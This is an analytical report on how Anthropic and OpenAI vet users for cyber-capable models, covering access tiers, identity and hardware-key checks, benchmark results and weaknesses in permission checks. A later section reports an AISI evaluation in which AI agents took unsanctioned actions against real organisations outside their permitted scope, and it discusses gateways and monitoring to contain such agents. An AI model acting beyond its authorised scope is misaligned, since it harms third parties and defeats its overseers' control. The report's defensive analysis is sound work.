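When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it chose the users itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic added about 150 more in 15 countries, for a total of about 200, but declined to name them. Outsiders therefore could not compare the organisations Anthropic chose with those it left out.

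Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview without an invitation on the day of the announcement and kept using it, though not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reports that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic and that the group guessed the model's location using leaked information about the company's past practices. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

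These reports are all based on Bloomberg's, but the evidence is fairly good. Bloomberg had seen documents, and SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions screenshots and a live demonstration. If the account is right, Anthropic's choice of partners was not at fault. The contractor already had some access through work for Anthropic, so checks on Glasswing applicants would have missed the problem, just as checks on Trenchant's customers would have missed Peter Williams.

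Anthropic opened a second route on April 16, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, with classifiers that blocked risky security requests. Professionals whose work the classifiers blocked could apply to the first version of the Cyber Verification Program, which was free and had a single level of access. Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides the blocked work into dual-use work, such as exploiting a flaw, and work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. Approval lifted the blocks only on the dual-use work.

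For the next few months, Anthropic let defenders apply for fewer restrictions on its weaker models but still reserved Mythos mainly for Glasswing members. In June, Anthropic conceded that it didn't have safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos widely, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

In August Anthropic also began offering Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model. A customer of its Claude Security product gets a list of flaws in her company's code, with suggested repairs, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic therefore has less need to know whether she is honest, although a list of flaws would still help a thief who uploaded stolen code.

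On October 6 Anthropic merged Project Glasswing and the verification programme into one scheme with three tiers. Existing members did not have to apply again. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Glasswing members moved to the highest tier, Specialized Access, and kept the models they already used without a new review. The tier is meant for organisations that test safety-critical systems such as power grids, but Anthropic had chosen many Glasswing members because they maintained important software.

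### What each tier allows

The table gives the rules as they stood in early December 2026, based mainly on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
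| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Testing firms and in-house or government red teams | Organisations that test critical systems |
| Evidence | Proof of identity or business registration, description of the work | Also evidence of the firm's or team's testing work | Authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
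| Security controls | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, controls on outbound traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand | None |
| US government's part | None stated | None stated | Works with Anthropic on every review |

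In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a system offline), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. A Specialized user may look for a flaw in a power grid's controls, for example, but may not use it to damage a transformer. The ban on stated malicious purposes applies only to people who admit what they are doing, which GTG-1002's operators did not. At the Red Team level, classifiers still block the deployment of ransomware and tests of high-risk safety systems.

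Anthropic tested the tiers' safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 with a benchmark of ten multistage attacks, running each five times. Without programme access, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34, or 68%. With no safeguards, it succeeded 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

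The classifiers hardly hindered a Red Team user on these tasks. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic says the results give it confidence that it can safely share advanced skills with more defenders. The results support that claim for Defense Access. The safety of Red Team Access depends much more on whether Anthropic admits the right organisations and notices if one misbehaves, which a benchmark cannot test.

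An approved organisation decides which employees get access, within its seat limit. At the two higher tiers, it may add only members of the team named in its application. If it exceeds the limit in the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for developers, all of its workspaces lose programme access until it removes someone. By contrast, Defense Access on a Team subscription relaxes the safeguards for every user, including employees who don't work in security, such as accountants.

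### The rules from December 15

From December 15, 2026, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, such as a physical security key that works only on the genuine website. From that date, members can no longer use API keys, which are long passwords that let a program send requests to Claude. Until then, they can use API keys that last no more than seven days. Anthropic recommends that programs instead prove their identity and receive a credential that soon expires.

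A stolen AI key lets a criminal use an account without passing any identity check. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who stole a key while breaking into one organisation and used it for about three weeks, partly to attack others. If the key had expired after seven days, the attacker would have had access for at most a week, unless he could also steal its replacement.

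### Three applicants

The table covers three hypothetical applicants to the programme: a bug bounty hunter, a small testing firm and a power company's red team. It separates the evidence Anthropic can check from the claims it takes on trust. The last column lists things for which the published rules provide no check, though Anthropic may ask about them in a particular review.

| Applicant | Anthropic can verify | The applicant attests | No stated check |
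|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty hunter, Defense Access | Photo ID, public record of reported flaws | What she will use Claude for, how she secures her account | Her criminal record, whether she sells flaws, whether she obeys each bounty's rules |
| Small testing firm, Red Team Access | Business registration, two testers' certificates, public description of its services | Background checks, control of devices and network traffic | Each client's permission, the other testers' skill |
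| Power company's red team, Red Team Access | Entry in a sector registry, security certificate, testers' credentials | Background checks, prior authorisation of every test, control of devices and network traffic | Whether the person who authorised a test had authority over every system in it |

**The bug bounty hunter.** Companies that run bug bounties pay outsiders who find and report flaws under published rules. The hunter can apply only for Defense Access. She needs a paid subscription and a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and may be asked for a live selfie. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as a public bug bounty profile. A LinkedIn page or a screenshot is usually not enough.

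This lets a self-taught hacker get access without the exam fee, employer's recommendation or sponsor that she would need for British CHECK work. The tier covers checking whether a flaw is real, but exploit development requires Red Team Access, which individuals cannot apply for. If a company wants her to prove that a stranger could run commands on its server, Claude may refuse to help her write the exploit.

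Her record is also better evidence of skill than of honesty. Anthropic's report on misuse describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, his public profile could have looked much like hers.

A small firm with six testers and no CREST or CHECK accreditation could still apply with a recent credit, in its own name, for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. It could also use full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, or the right to assign CVE numbers itself. A CVE credit shows that somebody at the firm found a real flaw, but CHECK accreditation is much stronger evidence of how the firm treats clients' systems.

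If the firm has none of these, it must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its testing services. At least two of its testers must hold certificates such as the OSCP. It must also provide a client reference, or a redacted test report or statement of work, from the past 12 months. A reference is probably the best of the three, because Anthropic can call the client, while a redacted report may omit the client's name.

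The other four testers do not need certificates, but the firm must attest that it carries out background checks. A false attestation would presumably give Anthropic grounds to remove the firm. But KnowBe4 could truthfully have made the same attestation, because it ran a background check on the North Korean impostor it hired.

Even after approval, the firm may use Claude only on its own systems. It needs a separate approval to work for clients, normally for a "managed service". Its staff must operate Claude and review the results, and the client may receive only the finished work. To apply, the firm describes the service and names a security contact and a company officer who signs off on it. Anthropic aims to reply in about a week. It may remove a firm from the programme for serving customers without this approval.

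Anthropic approves the service as a whole, so the firm does not have to submit each client's letter of authorisation. If the clinic chain from the earlier example hired this firm, Anthropic would not learn in advance that the password in the settings file opened another company's database, and would depend on the tester to stop.

A firm that wants to sell a product built on Claude must register the product too. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products in which customers cannot direct the model or see its raw answers. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, because it would then have to consider the risk from customers as well as from the firm.

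The power company's red team does not automatically need Specialized Access. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, which reproduces Anthropic's announcement in Spanish, says that Red Team Access covers IT systems in critical sectors. That would be enough to test the billing system and the office network. The team probably needs Specialized Access to attack the controls that open and close circuit breakers.

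To get Red Team Access, the company must name the team and its leader and give the team's approximate size. It must also be listed in a registry for its sector and prove that it has a security programme, for example with a current ISO 27001 certificate. It must show that the team can do the work, through certificates, published research or a redacted internal report. Anthropic can check most of this, and some of it, such as the ISO certificate, comes from an independent auditor.

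The company must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. This is the programme's closest equivalent to the letter De Mercurio and Wynn carried in Iowa, and it has the same weakness, because the person who signs may lack authority over part of the target. For example, a power company's head of security could approve an attack on equipment that a supplier owns or runs.

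For Specialized Access, the company would have to show that it may test grid controls and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. The US government might know things Anthropic does not, for instance that a foreign intelligence service controls an applicant. But Anthropic's rules do not specify what the government looks at or what happens if it and Anthropic disagree. A foreign power company would also have to accept that American officials would help decide how it may test its own grid.

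### Monitoring and withdrawal

Members must normally let Anthropic retain data about their use of Claude so it can look for misuse. The programme also requires, by default, that people can review requests that automated systems flag. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies use AI models, does not yet support such reviews, so most of its customers cannot take part.

Anthropic's original *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations under zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic does not keep their data. Anthropic has since relaxed this rule, and an organisation with an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can now use the programme for internal work with zero retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems that they control. Both arrangements protect confidential work, such as a bank's list of unrepaired security flaws. However,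 classifiers that screen requests as they arrive would have trouble detecting a group like GTG-1002, whose individual requests looked legitimate, and without records Anthropic would have much less to examine afterwards.

Records are also limited evidence of permission, because they may show that a tester attacked a particular address but not whether its owner had agreed. Anthropic would have to ask the tester or the owner to find out.

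Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can act much faster than a government revoking a security clearance, but members have less protection against mistakes. Someone who loses an American clearance can usually get a written explanation and appeal to a panel, but Anthropic does not promise either in its rules.

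### Refusals and complaints

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains why Anthropic might turn an organisation away. Anthropic considers whether the organisation's main business is defensive, whether its identity can be confirmed, what laws apply where it operates, and the risk that somebody could divert its access or compel it to hand that access over. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. It would therefore have extra doubts about Trenchant, even though the company sells exploits to the US government.

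A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. In the summer, Anthropic had offered an appeal form and admitted that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake.

Most published complaints concern the blocks that lead people to apply. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new settings in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Claude Code refused and sent him to the application form. AppSec Santa (2026) reports a similar refusal during analysis of a worm that stole data from Claude Code's own folders.

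Others had trouble applying. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user complained that Anthropic's form sent him back to Cursor, where he could find no way to apply. Cursor replied that it was working on a way to apply and would offer it to large business customers first. The October rules let customers apply through a link from their platform, but only if the platform participates.

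Anthropic's safeguards can still block approved users. In an email to an approved user in September, Anthropic (2026) explained how to report a wrongly blocked request and repeated that it would not approve ransomware development. The company still warns members in every tier that its safeguards may interrupt permitted work.

Two days is a reasonable wait for a researcher planning next month's work but too long for a company under attack. Hugging Face's staff needed help immediately during the July break-in. A security team that expects to need Claude in an emergency has to apply beforehand.

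Choosing who gets access also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Project Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with security firms that were not included. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work. The October programme improves on invitations by publishing its criteria, but Anthropic still applies them to its own customers.

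### Figures on benefits and misuse

Anthropic does not seem to have published how many applications it has received, approved or refused, or how many members it has removed for misuse. Without these numbers, outsiders cannot tell how selective the programme is, let alone how often it makes mistakes.

The company has published more about the benefits. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of the total had been rated critical or high severity by October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. But partners classified their findings differently, according to ETV Bharat, and nobody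 knows how many of the flaws they would have found without Mythos.

Anthropic also has some figures on misuse, but they do not separate out the programme's members. It studied 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026, before the programme began. Its September 2026 report covers cyber operations up to August and found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. This is mildly reassuring about the organisations that had Mythos at the time, but Anthropic could report only the misuse it had detected, and the period ended before it opened Mythos to applicants through the new tiers.

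## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI let individual professionals apply to its programme from the start, but it now keeps its strongest cyber models for organisations, and for the newest it chooses among organisations it has already approved. Anthropic moved partly in the opposite direction, starting with a list of chosen partners and later opening applications.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that could work alone for hours or days. OpenAI warned that its automated monitors might interrupt legitimate security work while it was still adjusting them. Professionals could reduce the interruptions by verifying their identity through an open application, but teams that wanted a more permissive model could only express interest in an invite-only scheme.

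### From the pilot to Blue and Red

In April OpenAI announced it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added tiers above basic approval. Members of the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled software without its source code. Defenders need this kind of analysis to work out what a suspicious program does. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating organisations, eight of them banks or other financial companies. At least three, including JPMorgan Chase, were also launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

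GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the tiers with a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. When an ordinary user asked for a working exploit, GPT-5.5 refused. For a user with trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. GPT-5.5 would not help that user run a command on a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to do so and tested it on a local copy. The request included the website's address but no evidence that its owner had agreed, so the model's answer depended on what OpenAI had already learned about the user.

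By August many defenders were complaining about refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI, which by then called the programme Daybreak, divided it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the filters around general models. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The tiers differ greatly on advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of such requests, in which GPT-5.6-Cyber completed most and the general model GPT-5.6 Sol refused most. Blue raised Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, because it removes the outer filters but leaves in place the model's training to refuse. OpenAI built the test around requests that general models tend to refuse,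 so it does not measure how much Blue helps with everyday work such as analysing malware.

The table lists the rules on OpenAI's help pages as of the end of November 2026. "Reduced" means the model refuses less security work than it does for the public.

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
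| Main uses | Secure code review, patching | Malware analysis, incident response, checking repairs | Authorised attacks, vulnerability research |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard refusals | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard refusals | Standard, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Reduced |
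| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, but only with separate approval |

In August, OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, although a few have access as an exception. A self-taught researcher who works alone therefore cannot apply for reduced refusals on Astra or any of the 6.2 models.

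### Who got Astra's full capabilities

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met the "Critical" cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that matches precautions to a model's risks. A model at that level can, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. In September, OpenAI gave a small group of "alpha testers" access to the full cyber capabilities. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and some companies already in the programme. OpenAI declined to name them.

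OpenAI said it would widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", which outsiders cannot check. In mid-November it was still working on this. By the end of the month, Blue users could get reduced refusals on Astra only if their organisation had Red approval.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for vulnerability research, on November 5. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, the model also has a "Critical" rating, and OpenAI gave it first to selected Red customers and planned to include all approved Red customers over the following weeks. Early users include Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks.

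### The checks, one by one

An individual applying for Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan, the Advanced Account Security setting turned on and a physical security key before OpenAI will look at their identity documents.

She then shows a government identity document to Persona, a company that verifies identities for OpenAI. OpenAI lists common reasons for failing a similar check on organisations that use its programming interface: the document is expired or altered, the photograph does not match a selfie, or the applicant has sent a scan instead of the original. KnowBe4's impostor used an altered stock photograph. To pass a check like this, he would have needed a convincing document with his own face and someone else's name, which would have been harder to produce.

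The next check is know-your-customer screening, a banking term for confirming who a customer is and looking for reasons not to deal with them, such as their name on a sanctions list. Biometric Update reported in 2025 that OpenAI had already used Persona for sanctions screening. OpenAI does not say which records it searches for Trusted Access. Such screening can exclude people whom a government has already named, but it would probably have found nothing on Peter Williams while he was selling Trenchant's exploits.

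OpenAI also considers other trust signals, such as device health, according to Biometric Update. Device health usually means whether a computer has current software and no signs of tampering. A thief is less likely to be in control of an account used from a healthy device.

After that, OpenAI relies largely on what the hunter tells it. She describes her intended use and agrees to a policy against cyber abuse, which prohibits dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorisation or beyond the permission given. If she lies, OpenAI has clear grounds to remove her, but it must first discover the lie.

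An administrator must approve and submit a company's application. OpenAI then reviews the company's security capabilities, the work it plans and the workspace it will use. Even after approval, access stays off until the workspace owner turns it on for particular employees or projects.

None of OpenAI's published checks tests a user's skill. OpenAI also does not list a criminal record check or ask for each client's letter of permission. For GPT-6 Cyber, it has added a check on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. However, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as staying "within the scope that researchers set", so if a tester mistakenly includes a supplier's database in that scope, the model could attack the database and still pass the check.

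### What the hardware key protects

The hardware key rule for individual members took effect on September 1, but existing members had until October 1, according to OpenAI's later guidance.

The security key stores a passkey, which uses a pair of linked cryptographic keys. OpenAI holds the public key, and the device holds the private key and never reveals it. When the hunter logs in, OpenAI's site sends a random challenge. Her device signs it with the private key, and OpenAI checks the signature with the public key. The device signs only for the genuine site, so an attacker can't use a fake login page to capture anything reusable.

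OpenAI does not accept a passkey on a phone or in a password manager as the required hardware key, because the credential must not be copied or synced to another device. During registration, the key sends signed information about its model, which lets OpenAI reject models it does not trust. OpenAI currently rejects two models made by TrustKey.

A successful login shows that somebody has the hunter's device, or another login method she registered, but not what she intends to do next. Peter Williams did not need to steal anyone's login at Trenchant, because his own gave him access to all the exploits he sold. A passkey would have correctly confirmed his identity as he copied them.

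The rule has also shut out at least one apparently legitimate member. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had belonged to the programme since April wrote that his work account could not use Advanced Account Security. He created a personal account, as OpenAI's support staff suggested, and passed Persona's check, but OpenAI still rejected him.

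### How objective are the criteria?

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that a company should not arbitrarily decide who gets to defend themselves. It promises "clear, objective criteria and methods", such as identity verification, and more automation over time. The argument has some force, because a rule that treats two hospitals with the same needs equally is fairer than inviting only those that somebody at OpenAI has heard of. An automated check can also handle thousands of applicants.

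The published criteria for individuals are mostly objective. An applicant must be at least 18, live in a region where the programme is available, have a paid plan, meet the account-security rules and pass the identity check. However, OpenAI's help pages do not list the excluded regions. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* says that OpenAI was also tightening access for "high-risk entities and jurisdictions". Yubico makes security keys, so it has an interest in the programme, but it has no obvious reason to invent that detail.

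OpenAI also uses its judgement to weigh "risk considerations", the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last criterion could favour a bank over a small clinic with the same need, because a bank's discoveries protect more people. OpenAI could defend that preference, but it would then be choosing whom to help first, which it said it wanted to avoid.

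OpenAI uses more discretion in granting access to more powerful models, so its promise of objective criteria describes Blue fairly well but Red much less well. The company does not publish minimum qualifications for Red, such as a professional certificate or credit for finding a known flaw, whereas Anthropic lists evidence of this kind for its middle tier. In August, The Next Web made the related criticism that the Preparedness Framework governs a model's capability but not who may use it.

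### When OpenAI says no

A refused applicant has little recourse. She can try again if the verification page offers another attempt. OpenAI's support staff can help with technical faults, but they cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Approved members can report a defensive request that a filter has wrongly blocked.

This makes mistakes hard to correct. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another forum user reported that OpenAI refused him even though he had passed Persona's check. Support told him they could not escalate the case or find out what was wrong. He also said Anthropic's programme had verified him instantly. People who are accepted without trouble rarely post about it, so complaints like this cannot show how often OpenAI wrongly refuses people.

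OpenAI has acknowledged a technical fault in its verification process. It corrected the fault, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and apologized. It did not say what the fault was or how many accounts it affected. Members who lost access had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval.

OpenAI could tell rejected applicants more about why they failed without helping criminals much. An applicant who learned that her document had expired or that her country was excluded could correct the problem or stop trying. OpenAI has better reason to withhold details about fraud signals, because an impostor could use them to prepare his next attempt.

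### Open applications or a short list

OpenAI argued for open applications in April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Large companies already have security teams, while a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software used in thousands of other products may have nobody to help her and is much less likely to be picked for access.

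Attackers can also avoid vetting by using open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Some security researchers say the limits on Blue leave them worse off than these attackers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Their argument is weaker when the hosted model is much more capable than any model people can download.

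The case for a short list of partners is strongest for such a model. A company with 50 partners can talk to each one, agree security terms and investigate unusual activity by hand. Starting with few partners and adding more later is also safer, because the company cannot undo an attack.

A short list of organisations may still cover many people. If 50 companies each give 100 employees access, 5,000 people can use the model, as many as in a programme with 5,000 individual members. If one person in 1,000 would misuse it, each programme includes about five misusers. The companies may notice them sooner because they supervise their staff, but the AI company has not checked those employees itself.

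OpenAI also limits some releases to a short list of users. On the day it promised broad access, it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In June it restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request and told the government who they were, while repeating that it believed in broad access (OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026)).

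Using both designs is reasonable. Blue gives many defenders modest extra help, so a quick check is proportionate, and a short list gives OpenAI time to learn how people use a model like Astra. But the delay harms small defenders, and OpenAI has set no end date. Price can also exclude them. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, but this will help a small water company only if OpenAI also approves the company.

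### Customers OpenAI cannot see

OpenAI's approval covers a customer's internal work. A penetration testing firm may use Daybreak against a client's systems with permission, but it may not resell access or let the client write prompts. If it did, OpenAI could not easily tell whether a request came from the approved tester. Firms that want to serve outside users must go through a separate partner programme.

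Approval also does not include zero data retention. Customers who already have it must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber. This presumably allows some screening for misuse without the usual data retention. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from network addresses that the customer has registered, so a stolen access key is of little use elsewhere.

Other companies' platforms create a similar problem. In August OpenAI began offering both tiers through Amazon Bedrock, where Anthropic's programme still excludes most customers. OpenAI still decides whom to approve there. At the end of November, it listed GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber as the Bedrock models for Daybreak, both older than the models it offered directly.

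### Membership figures and privacy

OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. It had already announced in April that it was expanding to thousands of individuals, so the figure does not show whether the programme has grown since. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many applicants it has refused, how many members it has suspended or how much abuse it has detected among members. When it launched GPT-6 Cyber, it said it was seeing more attempts to use its models to cause harm, but it gave no number and did not say whether any of the attempts came from users who had passed its checks.

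The identity checks have drawn objections. *OpenAI Non-Announcement* (2026), a forum post from February, relays a claim that a government server exposed 53 megabytes of source code from Persona's systems. The code allegedly described 269 verification checks, databases of faces and reports of suspicious activity to a US financial-crime agency. Nobody appears to have confirmed this independently, and an AI model wrote the post's summary. Even if the code is genuine, it does not show which checks Persona runs for OpenAI, because Persona could have written parts of it for banks, which must report suspicious transactions by law.

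OpenAI says verification helps it "evaluate access requests responsibly". That explains why it wants a passport, but not how long Persona keeps the image or who else can see it. These details matter particularly to security researchers because some publish under pseudonyms, and foreign intelligence services that target people with clearances would also be interested in a record of who may use advanced hacking tools.

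OpenAI may verify a company as a whole instead of checking each employee's identity. An employee of a Red customer may therefore never have to show Persona her passport, while an independent researcher must do so even to apply for Blue.

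## How well vetting people controls access to advanced AI

Security clearances, testers' exams and export licences were developed when hacking tools were of little use to people who could not hack. An advanced AI model supplies much of the skill and can work unattended, so vetting its users has to prevent more than these earlier checks did.

### When the model supplies the skill

According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI tested the first model able to complete expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience, in 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could write working exploits for people with no security training.

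The shortage of people with hacking skills used to protect computer systems without any vetting. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 people would break into company networks if they could, and that one person in 500 has the skill. If skill and intent are unrelated, only about two people are both willing and able. A model that gives everyone the skill raises that number to 1,000. Vetting that stopped 90% of them would still let through 100, which is 50 times as many as when skill was scarce and there was no vetting.

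Skilled people also tend to have more to lose. A tester with ten years' experience who sells a client's secrets risks her certifications, clearance and income, while a newcomer who relies on a model may risk only a subscription. This probably deters some people, but it is not very reliable. Peter Williams, for example, sold Trenchant's exploits even though he had a highly paid job to lose.

A gatekeeper should not count on an unskilled misuser getting stuck, because better models keep reducing what the user must contribute, as AISI's December 2026 test on a hardened network showed. Models still do not supply everything. When the group GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, and a user who cannot read an exploit may not notice that it has failed.

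Competence matters more for honest users. Suppose a hospital's IT manager asks a model to test her network, and the model proposes restarting a server to confirm a flaw. She needs to know that the monitors in intensive care also depend on that server. The person who ran the ping sweep that ruined a batch of silicon wafers lacked this kind of knowledge, and a ready-made exploit would not have provided it.

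An examiner could test whether a candidate can supervise an AI agent by giving her the agent's plan, in which one address belongs to a supplier, and seeing whether she stops the agent before it acts on that address. The CRT and OSCP+ exams can't test this skill because they don't allow AI models.

### When an agent exceeds its user's permission

An AI agent plans and carries out actions by itself, so it can go beyond what its user has permission to do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation in July 2026 in which some agents took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. OpenAI says the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits.

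The testers worked for a government institute and had good reason to run the test, so vetting them more strictly would not have helped. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, partly because cautious people outside the test stopped the most serious attempts.

AISI warns against reading too much into a small number of cases. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. Ordinary subscribers do not work under those conditions, but approved penetration testers come closer to them, because the higher tiers of both companies' programmes remove many of the filters and the testers may work on live systems.

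OpenAI claims in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in AISI's test. This is OpenAI's own comparison, and a tester would still need to know how often Astra strays. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. That may hinder a suspected criminal, but it does not restrain an agent working for someone with a clean record.

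Closer supervision by the user has limits too. Suppose a tester runs 20 agents that each take one action a minute. If she needs ten seconds to judge an action, she can check 360 of the 1,200 actions they take in an hour, and she has to leave the other 70% to the agents or to automatic limits.

Vetting lets an AI company establish who is responsible for an agent, much as CHECK makes a team leader responsible for her team, but it cannot keep the agent within what the vetted person is permitted to do. AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on the model obeying its limits. AISI is adding finer network controls, as well as monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

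### Letting a machine check permission

An AI company could also use automatic limits to check that users have permission to test their targets, since companies that vet users still mostly take their word for this. OpenAI relies on the scope a user sets for GPT-6 Cyber, but a company could instead ask for proof that the user's client controls the target.

Suppose the chain of clinics from the earlier example hires a tester to attack its booking website. One possible check would work like this:

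1. The tester enters the website's address, the dates and the permitted methods in her account with the AI company.
2. The company generates a long random code for this request.
3. The clinics' administrator adds the code to the public settings of their domain name, which tell other computers where to find the website. Only someone who controls the domain can change them.
4. The company looks up the settings and finds the code. It then sends the scope to the clinics' director, who approves it with a digital signature, so that the company can detect any later change.
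5. Whenever the agent tries to contact a machine, a gateway outside the model compares the destination and the time with the signed scope, and blocks anything the scope does not allow.
6. The company repeats the lookup every day. The agent loses access when the code disappears or the test period ends.

Organisations that issue security certificates for websites already use a similar test of control. In the clinics' case, the software company's reminder database is not in the signed scope, so the gateway would block the connection even if the tester told the agent to use the password she had found.

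The check can still fail because someone can control a domain name without controlling the machine it points to. A criminal can register a name, point it at a hospital's server and pass step 4. The AI company could require a second code on the server itself, but an intruder who had already broken in could put the code there.

The person who controls the domain may also lack the authority to approve an attack. An administrator, or someone who has stolen the administrator's password, can often edit the settings without being entitled to sign for the company. A signature would not have settled the dispute over the Iowa courthouse either.

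The gateway also works only if the agent's traffic passes through it. If the model writes a program and the tester runs it on her own laptop, the AI company cannot block the program's connections. The company could require agents to run only on machines it controls, but some testing firms would refuse to send confidential client work there.

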